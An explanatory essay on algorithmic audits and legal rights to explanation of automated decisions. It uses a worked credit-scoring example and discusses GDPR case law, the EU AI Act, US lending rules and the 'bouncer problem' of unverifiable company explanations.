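# Algorithmic auditing as a way to explain automated decisions

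## What is an algorithmic audit, and what counts as explaining a decision?

Lenders, employers and welfare agencies leave many decisions about people wholly or largely to software, and the people affected often cannot find out the reasons for a decision. One proposed remedy is an algorithmic audit, in which someone with the necessary skill and access methodically checks the system against a stated claim, expectation or standard and reports the findings. The method grew out of experiments on housing and job discrimination. It suits some kinds of explanation better than others.

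When a bank refuses a woman a loan within seconds of her applying, she might ask which facts about her counted and how heavily, or what would have had to be different for the bank to lend. She might also ask whether the bank treats other people like her the same way, and why it uses this rule at all.

To learn which facts in her file counted and what would have changed the result, she needs an individual explanation, which gives the reasons why one person got one decision. To learn how the bank treats other people and why it picked the rule, she needs a system-level explanation, which covers what drives the decisions across many people and why somebody built the system that way. She can easily get one without the other. The bank could truthfully tell her that her income was too low, and she would still not know whether the same income was enough for her neighbour. A statistical study of 100,000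 of the bank's decisions could answer that question without examining her case.

### Explaining one refusal

An invented scoring rule makes this concrete. Suppose the bank gives one point for every $1,000 of annual income, adds three points for each year at the current address, takes off eight for each recent late payment, and lends to anyone who reaches 30:

score = income in thousands + 3 × years at address − 8 × late payments

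The applicant earns $30,000, has lived at her address for two years and has paid late twice. Her score is 30 + 6 − 16 = 20, and the bank turns her down.

One way to explain the refusal is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the result. This requires something to compare her with. Suppose the average applicant earns $42,000, has four years at the same address and one late payment, and scores 46. Her score is 26 points lower, with 12 points of the gap due to income, 8 to late payments and 6 to her time at her address, so income counted most. But if we compare her with applicants who also earn $30,000, income contributes nothing, though neither she nor the rule has changed.

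A counterfactual explanation instead states what would have had to differ in the applicant's data for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions, to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time. The Oxford Internet Institute, where Wachter and Mittelstadt worked, describes them as giving the minimum conditions for a different outcome without setting out the algorithm's full logic. In this case, the decision would have changed if the applicant had had an income of $40,000, a clean payment record, or six years at her address instead of two.

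The attribution scores don't show any of this. They attribute 8 points to late payments, but if she had paid late once, like the average applicant, she would have scored 28 and the bank would still have refused her. Counterfactuals can also leave out useful information. Three are true here, and the bank may mention only one, perhaps the one she can do least about. Saying that "$40,000 would have been enough" also doesn't establish whether $40,000 is a sensible thing to ask for. Whether the law requires the bank to give her either kind of explanation is a separate question.

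### Explaining the system

"Does the bank treat others like me the same?" can mean two things: whether applicants with the same figures get the same answer, and whether some groups are turned down more often than others. The invented rule does give the same answer to anyone with the same three figures. But the points for years at an address count against people who move often, including recent immigrants, and a rule applied consistently can still reject one group far more often than another. Nobody can see that from a single file. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) argue in *Auditing Algorithms* that one person's trial and error can catch some harms on online platforms, but others show up only in a systematic statistical investigation, because the software shows different things to different people.

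It is harder still to explain why the bank chose the rule, because the answer may not be in the software. *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions*, by Rieke, Bogen and Robinson, defines automated decisions broadly, as decisions made with the aid of systems that limit human judgment, and treats a system's purpose and the policies around it as things to examine separately from its code. Most credit scores, the paper points out, predict the relative likelihood of something like a default, not general responsibility or character. When employers began using the scores to judge job applicants, advocates who knew the scores' purpose had a strong argument against the practice that required no technical details. In the paper's mortgage example, software turns a credit file into a score, which human analysts then review as part of the final decision, so an explanation of the software alone would leave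 out the analysts' role.

A system-level explanation covers what a system does and why, and in an old airline case these two parts came from different sources. American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights on most airlines. Agents and competitors noticed that the first flight on the screen was often American's, even when it was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The rival airlines compiled data on what the system displayed. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, counts this work among the earliest known audits of this kind. The reason for the pattern came from American's president, Robert Crandall, who told Congress that preferential display of its flights was the whole reason the airline had built the system. Sandvig and colleagues recount that in 1984 the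 US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

### What makes a test an audit

*Auditing AI* (MIT Press, 2026), which Metaxa and ten co-authors wrote as the Marquand House Collective, defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos, 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*). Guillaud (2026), in *Auditer l’IA*, a French review of the book, adds that the standards include legal requirements, and that auditors need not see how a system works inside to gather evidence of its behaviour.

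Claims, expectations and standards lead to different tests. If the bank claims that its model ignores sex, an auditor can change only the sex listed on a set of applications and see whether any decision changes. If applicants expect identical files to get identical answers, the auditor can submit the same file twice. A legal standard on discrimination might require the auditor to compare approval rates between groups.

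However, an audit can meet this definition without explaining anything. It may find only that the bank approves one group less often than another. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) found that people use the term "auditing" for work with quite different goals. Some auditors look for discrimination. Others check whether a system works consistently and as promised, or measure how accurate it is for different groups. Some try to uncover how the algorithm works, often by something like reverse engineering, and their work comes closest to providing an explanation.

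Vecchione and colleagues also complain that people commonly call any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that when a law requires an "audit", the word may mean a self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent outsiders with access to the relevant data. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) defines an AI audit broadly in its *glossary of terms*, as an evaluation of performance, process or both against transparent criteria, whoever carries it out. In the Penn Engineering interview, Metaxa describes auditing more narrowly, as probing a system systematically from outside, measuring its outputs and inferring how it works.

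Algorithmic audits differ from financial audits, in which a company has to give the auditor its records. Auditors of AI systems, Metaxa says, typically work without the company's consent or cooperation, which makes their job much harder.

### From paired testers to software

The discrimination test is a closer ancestor of the algorithmic audit. Activists in the 1940s began visiting housing providers to see whether they treated people of colour equally, according to *AI Auditing*, lecture slides by Head and Metaxa. Vecchione and colleagues explain that American civic groups and researchers of that period had no civil rights statutes to enforce, so they relied on persuasion, using information about discrimination. Once such laws existed, tests became a way of enforcing them. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person audits of how landlords and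 sellers treated Black tenants and homebuyers. Sandvig and colleagues date the start of audit studies proper to this work.

In a paired test, two people go through the same process, for example by applying for the same flat. The researchers match them as closely as possible on everything except the trait under study, such as race. If the landlord treats them differently, and the pattern holds over many pairs, race is the likely cause. The weak point is the matching, since two people always differ in more than one way.

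Researchers avoided this problem by sending written applications instead of people. In the best-known example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés, varying the names. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding ones. The study applied counterfactual reasoning to a labour market by changing one entry in an application, keeping the rest fixed, and comparing the responses.

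An audit gives only a partial explanation. Head and Metaxa also cite a study by Joanna Lahey, who sent out résumés for women aged 35 to 62 in Massachusetts and Florida and found that a younger worker was at least 42% more likely than an older one to be offered an interview. The study measured the effect of age, but the reason for it is less certain. Head and Metaxa say only that employers were likely relying on economic stereotypes about older workers rather than personal prejudice. The same difficulty arises when the loan applicant asks for the bank's reasons.

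Tests of this kind also examine only one stage of a longer process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of those studies followed applicants as far as a job offer, while the rest stopped at the callback. The review found substantial further discrimination after the callback. An audit of the bank's scoring software would likewise miss what the analysts do with the score.

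In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues proposed turning the method on internet platforms. They sketched five designs:

- reading the code itself
- asking users what a platform has shown them
- sending the platform automated requests and collecting the results
- creating fake users, or "sock puppets", who differ in a chosen trait
- recruiting real people to act as testers

The sock puppet method derives directly from paired testing. The paper rates recruited testers as the most promising option, largely because automated tests seemed likely to run into legal trouble.

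Sandvig and colleagues also noted that the housing audits of the 1970s estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an algorithm audit usually examines one company's system. They warned that this makes an algorithm audit more confrontational, and companies with something to hide will resist. The narrower target is also an advantage for anyone who wants an explanation, because an audit of a bank's scoring rule examines the same rule that turned the applicant down. A rejected tenant could learn little about her own landlord from a finding about landlords in general.

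### Auditors and access

Audits differ in who does them. The auditee is the organisation whose system is being tested. In an internal audit, the auditee's own staff test the system. In a contracted audit, the auditee pays a firm to test it. Independent auditors, such as a university group or a newspaper, neither work for the auditee nor take its money. NTIA's definition covers all three types. Diakopoulos notes that other definitions make independence central, because a conflict of interest may make the information unreliable.

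When a bank's product team tests its own model before launch, for instance to see how well it predicts defaults, Diakopoulos would call that an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise. The team may use the same statistics as an auditor, but its position is different because it built the model and presumably wants to ship it. According to Diakopoulos, the value of an internal audit for accountability depends on how much power and independence the unit doing it has. A separate department that can test the bank's public claims and report a failure over the product team's objections is doing something closer to an audit.

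Audits also differ in what the auditor can see. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the system, called queries, and observe the outputs. An auditor with white-box access can inspect the model's internals, such as its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The amount of access affects what an audit can find. In the invented example, a black-box auditor would have to submit many applications to work out that the system deducts eight points for a late payment, whereas a white-box auditor could read the figure directly.

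Neither could learn from the model why the bank settled on eight. An auditor needs the bank's documents and its staff to find that out. Diakopoulos observes that audits of how an organisation governs its systems rely more on case studies, journalism and even ethnography to establish who knew what, and when.

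## What does the law entitle a person to be told?

A person who is refused credit is entitled to different information depending on where she lives. In the European Union, she can demand an explanation of how the bank used her data to reach its decision. Lawyers argued for years over whether that right existed, until the EU's highest court confirmed it in February 2025. Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give their main reasons for refusing credit, but they don't have to explain how those reasons counted against the applicant. Neither system requires the bank to tell her much about how it treats other applicants.

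### The text of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are broad exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

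Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right of access, which lets them ask an organisation what data it holds about them. For automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, paragraph 1(h) also requires the organisation to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without waiting for a request.

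The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71, part of the preamble, but not in Article 15 or Article 22. The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of an automated decision, and the safeguards it lists include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital is not binding by itself.

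### The argument over a right to explanation

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman asserted that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation", and the press took up the phrase. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in 2017 in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished an explanation of how a system functions from an explanation of a specific decision. A credit-scoring company can describe the types of data its system considers before anyone applies. It has to score an applicant before it can tell her what score she got, which of her data it used and how heavily it weighed each item.

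Wachter and colleagues accepted that the GDPR gives people a limited right to learn how an automated system functions, which they called a "right to be informed". They denied that it gives people a right to the reasons for a specific decision. Their best evidence was that an earlier draft had included a right to such reasons, which the legislators appeared to have deliberately left out of the binding text.

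Selbst and Powles replied later in 2017, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, that both papers had neglected the words "meaningful information about the logic involved". The information has to mean something to the person who receives it, who is presumably not a technical expert. They proposed judging it by what she can do with it. If the GDPR lets her contest a decision, she needs to understand the decision well enough to do so. They argued that she should also be able to tell whether she has a claim for discrimination.

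That last test is a demanding one, since a single file can't show whether a rule rejects one group more often than another.

Both papers also recognised a problem with the word "solely". It is unclear whether a decision still counts as solely automated if a clerk glances at the computer's answer before sending the refusal. Wachter and colleagues suggested that even trivial human involvement might take a decision outside Article 22 and so remove the duty to inform. Selbst and Powles thought this reading would leave the provisions with almost no purpose. Europe's data protection authorities sided with Selbst and Powles in draft guidelines in 2017, which said that oversight had to be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision. The final version, in February 2018, advised organisations to find simple ways of conveying the rationale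 or the criteria behind a decision, but did not require them to disclose the full algorithm.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the EU settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the proceedings as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough.

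CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had. It had only sent her a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score was odd because it showed that she had very good credit standing.

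In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR. The ruling became final, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so. The council thought the company had done enough, although it had provided nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again, this time in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to hand over. The expert's list included:

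- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data earned the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's own, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

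A preliminary question was whether a scoring company makes a "decision" when the phone operator turns the customer away. The Court of Justice had ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the business that receives the score draws strongly on it. Otherwise the scoring company could deny having refused anyone, and the operator could say it didn't know how the score worked.

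In CK's case the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for her. The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, even if the system is complicated. The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right, much as Selbst and Powles had, arguing that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

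Because of the words "actually applied", Dun & Bradstreet could not satisfy the duty by describing how it scores people in general. If the Vienna court found that the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable one sent to CK, the company would have to explain the difference.

The Court ruled that neither an algorithm or other "complex mathematical formula" alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, since most people could not understand them. A company therefore can't give people like CK an explanation they have no way to follow, but if it explains the decision clearly, it doesn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

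Instead, the Court suggested telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the sceptics of 2017, had proposed with Russell. The Court didn't specify which change a company should mention when several would have changed the result, as with the bank's applicant.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

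Austrian law generally denied access to personal data when disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion because the interests must be weighed in each case. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

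CK might therefore not get the formula or the list of other people's scores, but a judge or an official would have to examine whatever the company wanted to withhold. The GDPR already gives data protection authorities the power to obtain all the information they need for their work, and it binds their staff to professional secrecy.

The ruling is less clear about what the body should do with the material. The Vienna court had asked whether an authority or court should independently verify the company's explanation. It pointed out that without some check, a company could simply give false information, and it saw clear indications that Dun & Bradstreet's account was contrary to the facts. The Luxembourg court's answer requires the body to balance the competing rights and determine the extent of access, but does not expressly require anyone to run CK's data through the formula and check whether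 it produces the same score.

An authority that had the formula and the data could do that, which is one reason some people expect GDPR enforcement to lead to audits. But it would need staff who understand scoring models, and the Vienna court needed an outside expert just to decide what to ask for.

The ruling didn't end CK's case, because the Court interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court (Court of Justice of the EU, press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). More than five years after CK won in Austria, she had a clearer statement of what the company must tell her, but the Vienna court still had to apply it.

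### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains another right to explanation. When an organisation uses certain types of high-risk AI system in a decision about a person, Article 86 lets her ask it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure. The high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include credit scoring that can deny someone a loan and software that sorts CVs.

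Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR may not cover. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a system's output, even if a human makes the final decision. In the mortgage process that Rieke and colleagues described, analysts review a software-generated score before the lender decides. If their review is genuine, the lender can argue that the decision isn't "solely" automated and that Article 15(1)(h) doesn't apply, but Article 86 still could. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so a fully automated refusal remains largely a matter for the GDPR.

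An organisation needs records to explain a decision weeks or months later. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, and both suppliers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties only partly support Article 86, because the Act links logging to detecting risks and monitoring how a system operates, and does not require a log to contain reasons. A log might show that the bank's model gave an applicant 20 points on a certain day, but not why. If she asks after a year, the log might already have been deleted.

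Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. It postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendments neither reword nor delay it, so on paper it has applied since August.

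In practice, Article 86 has little to apply to while Sections 1 to 3 are postponed. Section 1 contains the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. Sections 2 and 3 contain the logging duties and the duty to tell people when an organisation uses such a system to make or assist decisions about them. A bank could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally "high-risk" until December 2027, so nobody can invoke Article 86 against the bank before then. An applicant could reply that the legislators postponed other provisions but chose not to postpone Article 86. The bank seems to have the better argument, but the text doesn't settle the matter.

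The new version of Article 111 further improves the bank's position. High-risk systems already in service when the postponed rules start to apply come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that. A lender that introduces a scoring model in 2026 and leaves its design alone might never have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation of decisions based on it. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, such as software that assesses benefit claims, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

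### The proposal to amend the GDPR

A separate European Commission proposal, which is not law as of early December 2026, would revise Article 22 of the GDPR and give organisations more grounds for refusing access requests. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as employment and credit. It also objects that organisations could refuse, delay or charge for requests they consider abusive or not exclusively related to data protection.

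The change to access requests could matter as much as the change to Article 22, because people use access requests to obtain the kind of explanation that CK won. If the loan applicant asks for the bank's reasons so that she can sue for discrimination, the bank might say that her purpose has nothing to do with data protection. Turki, in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026), reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the proposal would weaken employees' rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

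The change to Article 22 may not survive. An early draft of the compromise between member states appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the next stage as three-way talks with the Parliament and the Commission. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, by the count in GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Until the talks produce a law, Articles 15 and 22 remain as the Court of Justice interpreted them.

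### American lenders' reasons

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she fell short of the qualifying score. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so it doesn't matter whether the decision was "solely" automated. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated that a lender can't use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for not giving specific reasons.

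The reasons can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's residence was too short, and advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also allows the lender to pick reasons from a credit score by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed.

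The two methods can give different answers. Compared with the bank's average applicant, the woman in the invented example lost 12 points on income, 8 on late payments and 6 on time at her address. Suppose that people who just pass earn $33,000 on average, have spent five years at their address and have paid late twice, for a score of 32. Compared with them, she lost 9 points on time at her address, 3 on income and none on late payments. Her main problem is therefore income by the first method but time at her address by the second, which doesn't count her late payments as a reason. Regulation B accepts either method, but she wouldn't learn from either that an income of $40,000 would have been enough.

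If the lender used a credit score from an outside agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to see that score and the key factors that lowered it. American federal law requires much less disclosure outside credit. For example, it gives job applicants no general right to learn why an automated system rejected them.

### California's rules

California has gone further for some decisions. Its privacy agency's regulations on "automated decisionmaking technology" took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. As in Europe, token human review doesn't exempt a decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret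 the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

In California, businesses must notify people before using automated decision-making technology on them and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. On request, a business must explain why it used the technology, how the technology processed the person's information to produce an output, and how the business used that output in the decision. This is fairly close to what the Court of Justice requires, except that a Californian business can leave trade secrets out of its answer without first submitting them to an authority or court.

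The rules also have a large gap in lending, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs how financial institutions handle their customers' data. Much of what a bank collects from a loan applicant falls under that act, so a Californian whose bank refuses her a loan will often get only the short list of reasons in her federal notice.

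## Why propose an audit instead of relying on the decision-maker's explanation?

A bank that has to explain a refusal writes the explanation itself, and the applicant usually can't check it. People who propose audits give four main reasons for involving someone else. Regulators can demand more than an applicant can. Many systems are too complicated to describe in a letter. The reasons for one person's refusal can't show how a system treats a group. And a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the stated reason was the real one. This last problem is the hardest to solve, and experiments with language models have made it more pressing. But an auditor can also clear a system without telling the applicant why the bank refused her.

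### Regulators can demand more

Casey (2018) complained in *The Next Chapter in the GDPR's "Right to Explanation" Debate* that lawyers arguing over whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation had overlooked a bigger change. Chapters 6 and 8 of the law gave Europe's data protection authorities much stronger powers to investigate companies, order corrections and punish offenders.

Casey reasoned that the authorities who enforce a vaguely worded right decide in practice what it means. By 2018 they had published guidelines on this one, and he concluded that the right plainly existed. He conceded that it might not entitle people to a complete account of their own cases, but he thought its real force came from combining it with auditing and "data protection by design", which means building safeguards into a system from the start. He predicted that both practices would probably become the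 "new gold standard" for companies using machine learning. *Rethinking Explainable Machines* (Casey, Farhangi and Vogl, 2019) covers the same theme, and its subtitle includes the phrase "the Rise of Algorithmic Audits in Enterprise".

The threat of an audit makes a bad explanation riskier for the decision-maker. Without that threat, a bank that sends an applicant a careless letter risks a complaint from someone who can't see the model. If an authority may examine the model and thousands of past decisions, the bank needs reasons that hold up when checked against both.

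Casey was correct that the right existed, but the Court of Justice of the EU only settled the matter seven years later. The authorities' powers didn't help CK much either, since years of litigation followed the Austrian authority's order. Edwards and Veale (2018) had warned of such problems in *Enslaving the Algorithm*. Authorities could now impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, but they were badly underfunded, and few of their lawyers and civil servants had the technical knowledge to examine a model. So European law allows regulators to audit but does not ensure that they will.

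The GDPR also makes companies do some of the examining themselves. Article 35 requires them to assess the likely effects of high-risk data processing before it starts. The authorities' draft guidance called for an assessment when there are two or more warning signs, and a credit-scoring system has at least two, since it scores people and makes automated decisions that significantly affect them. Kaminski and Malgieri (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR*, considered the focus on a right to explanation too narrow and wanted companies to use these assessments to produce "multi-layered explanations". According to a summary of *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR*, the layers include general information about the algorithm, explanations for groups, and legal justifications. For the bank, that could mean describing the scoring rule, explaining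 how it treats people who move often, and giving the legal grounds for turning this applicant down.

An impact assessment would make the bank think about groups before it refused anyone. But the bank writes the assessment itself and, as Edwards and Veale point out, doesn't have to publish it, so it is at best an internal audit. Early drafts of the GDPR would have made an assessment mandatory wherever there was a risk of discrimination, but the legislators moved that requirement into the preamble.

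### Too complicated for a letter

Gryz and Rojszczak (2021), in *Black box algorithms and the rights of individuals*, base their argument on a system that recommended songs for KKBOX, a large Asian music streaming service. The raw data contained facts such as a listener's age and a song's length and singer. From these, the designers calculated further inputs, such as the number of songs per listening session, and ended up with 185 inputs, about ten times the original number. Some of the calculated inputs turned out to be extremely important, so an honest explanation of a recommendation would have to mention facts that are not in the original data.

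An explanation would also have had to cover five algorithms, whose predictions the system combined in a weighted average. The combined model included more than 1,000 decision trees, which are branching sequences of questions. The trees had 10 to 20 branches at each point and at least 16 levels.

Someone who asks "why X?" usually wants to know why the decision was X rather than the Y they hoped for. Even in the KKBOX system, which only chooses songs, many decision trees lead to X and many to Y. Gryz and Rojszczak argue that nobody can reduce them to one simpler tree, because the algorithm has already simplified them as far as it can.

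The example shows only that a layperson couldn't follow a full description of the model, and the Court of Justice doesn't require such a description. The company could give a counterfactual explanation without describing any trees. It could change a few facts in the person's record, recalculate the 185 inputs, run all five algorithms again and report a change that would have altered the result. The bank also chose to use a complex model. If it used the invented rule with three figures, it could print the whole rule in its letter.

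Gryz and Rojszczak see a use for explanations even when they are hard to understand. Most people couldn't follow a technical account of a plane crash or a medical error, but they can still go to court, and the court can appoint experts. On this view, complexity is a reason to give the explanation to somebody who can assess it. Gryz and Rojszczak discuss two ways of doing so.

One option is logging, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. The person affected would see the main parameters behind the decision, and a regulator would see more. A financial supervisor could oversee the storage of a credit-scoring system's logs, so that the lender couldn't quietly edit them. However, some neural networks contain no readable reasons to record. A model that keeps learning also changes, so its designers can't fix in advance what is worth recording. If they let the system choose what to record, someone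 has to check the recorder.

Gryz and Rojszczak prefer certification, which is closer to an audit. An outside body would check that the developers had built and tested the system to proper standards, and would confirm statistically that its decisions were reliable. To encourage companies to take part, the law could presume that a certified system's decisions are correct, so that anyone challenging one would have to prove a malfunction. For the loan applicant, this could easily be worse than no audit at all, because she would have to prove the malfunction without access to the system.

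The history of privacy seals is also discouraging. Edwards and Veale observe that a certification scheme depends on its members' fees, and that members may leave for a more lenient scheme if it punishes them too hard. TrustE, one of the largest privacy seals, had a long record of overlooking major data breaches by its members or penalising them lightly.

Even a simple rule can be hard to judge. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish models that people can't read from models they can read but can't make sense of. Suppose the bank took four points off the score of any applicant who filled in the form in capital letters. The rule is clear and might predict defaults, but an applicant who learned of it couldn't say whether it was a reasonable ground for refusing a loan. People normally judge such rules by intuition, which is little help with a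 statistical pattern nobody expected.

Selbst and Barocas would look at how the developers arrived at the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. A refusal letter won't contain this information, but an auditor with access to the development records might find it. Gillis and Simons make a related case for justification. They want more focus on holding whole systems to account and less on giving technical explanations to isolated individuals.

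### One person can't see the pattern

Individual rights only help people who have the time to use them. Requesting personal data already takes a great deal of persistence, and mainly journalists and insiders do it effectively, according to Edwards and Veale. They expected even fewer people to use a right to explanation, particularly where legal aid is scarce and people can't sue as a group. The explanation may also arrive too late to help the person who asked.

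Suppose every refused applicant did ask for an explanation. The bank refuses 80 people because they have not lived at their address for long, and 60 of them are recent immigrants. It truthfully gives this reason in all 80 letters, without mentioning immigration. Someone who collected the letters still couldn't tell whether the bank refuses immigrants at a higher rate than other people, because approved applicants don't get letters. If 100 immigrants and 200 other people applied, the bank refused 60% of the immigrants and 10% of the others. If 600 immigrants and 50 others applied, it refused 10% of the immigrants and 40% of the others. An auditor with the full list of applications can calculate the actual rates.

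Edwards and Veale add that designers rarely build bias into a system on purpose, so even disclosed weights may show no sign of it. They mention volunteers who installed a browser tool, WhoTargetsMe, to track political adverts during a British general election. Because advertisers aimed each advert at particular people, no outsider could see them all, and the volunteers' count was partial and unrepresentative.

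Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale worry that a right to explanation could become as ineffective as consent to privacy policies, which hardly anybody reads. They call this the "transparency fallacy", in which people get the illusion of a remedy and the pressure for a better one disappears. Their earlier article, *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), had concluded that the right was unlikely to be a complete remedy for algorithmic harms.

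The arithmetic about groups is hard to dispute. The claim about burden is empirical and dates from 2018, and the Uber drivers' access requests suggest it was a little too pessimistic. Edwards and Veale would keep individual rights in any case. They also want organisations to be able to complain on people's behalf. Article 80 of the GDPR allows this if the person asks them to, and member states may allow it even if nobody does. But such organisations would need data and models too, and in 2018 there appeared to be no reported British case of a court ordering a party to hand over the source code of a decision-support system.

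### The bouncer problem

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) uses a story to explain a proof about remote services, which are systems that people can reach only by sending in data and getting an answer back. In the story, a bouncer turns people away from a club because of the colour of their skin. He won't say so, because that would be illegal, so he tells a customer that she can't come in wearing trainers. She is wearing trainers, so his explanation fits what she can see.

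In the proof, the explanation "trainers" clears the bouncer of discriminating by skin colour only if he refuses everyone who wears them. If he does, skin colour made no difference to this customer, since he would have refused anyone in trainers. But she can check only that she was wearing trainers and that this reason fits her refusal, not whether he refuses everyone else in trainers.

Le Merrer and Trédan make this precise by splitting the facts about a person into legitimate ones, L, and ones the company doesn't want to admit using, D. A decision rule C is legitimate if changing D never changes the result:

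C(L, D) = C(L, D′) for every L and every pair D, D′

This claim is about all possible applicants, but a single decision shows the value of C for only one. Some legitimate rule would have given her the same answer and the same reason, whatever the answer was, so her evidence fits an honest company and a dishonest one equally well.

The bank's applicant is in the same position. Suppose she was born abroad, and the bank tells her that it refused her because she earns less than $40,000. Here are two rules it might have followed:

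| Applicant | Refuse anyone earning under $40,000 | Refuse anyone born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $30,000, born abroad (her) | Refuse | Refuse |
| Earns $30,000, born locally | Refuse | Lend |
| Earns $50,000, born abroad | Lend | Refuse |

She sees only the top row, where the rules give the same result. To tell the rules apart, somebody has to see another row, which a paired test provides. The expert in CK's case wanted other people's scores for the same reason.

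A counterfactual explanation is slightly more useful than a bare reason because it makes a prediction that the applicant can test. If the bank tells a rejected applicant that an income of $40,000 would have been enough, she can apply again when she earns that much and see whether the bank accepts her. That would give her one more example of how the bank decides, though it may take her several years to get it.

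Le Merrer and Trédan's proof is strong because it holds even when the dishonest company must always give an explanation that fits the person's data and agrees with the decision. A law with weaker requirements couldn't rule out dishonesty either. They also found that collecting several explanations and looking for contradictions had a low chance of catching the company in practical settings. Comparing decisions is more promising, although a company can try to deceive an auditor as well.

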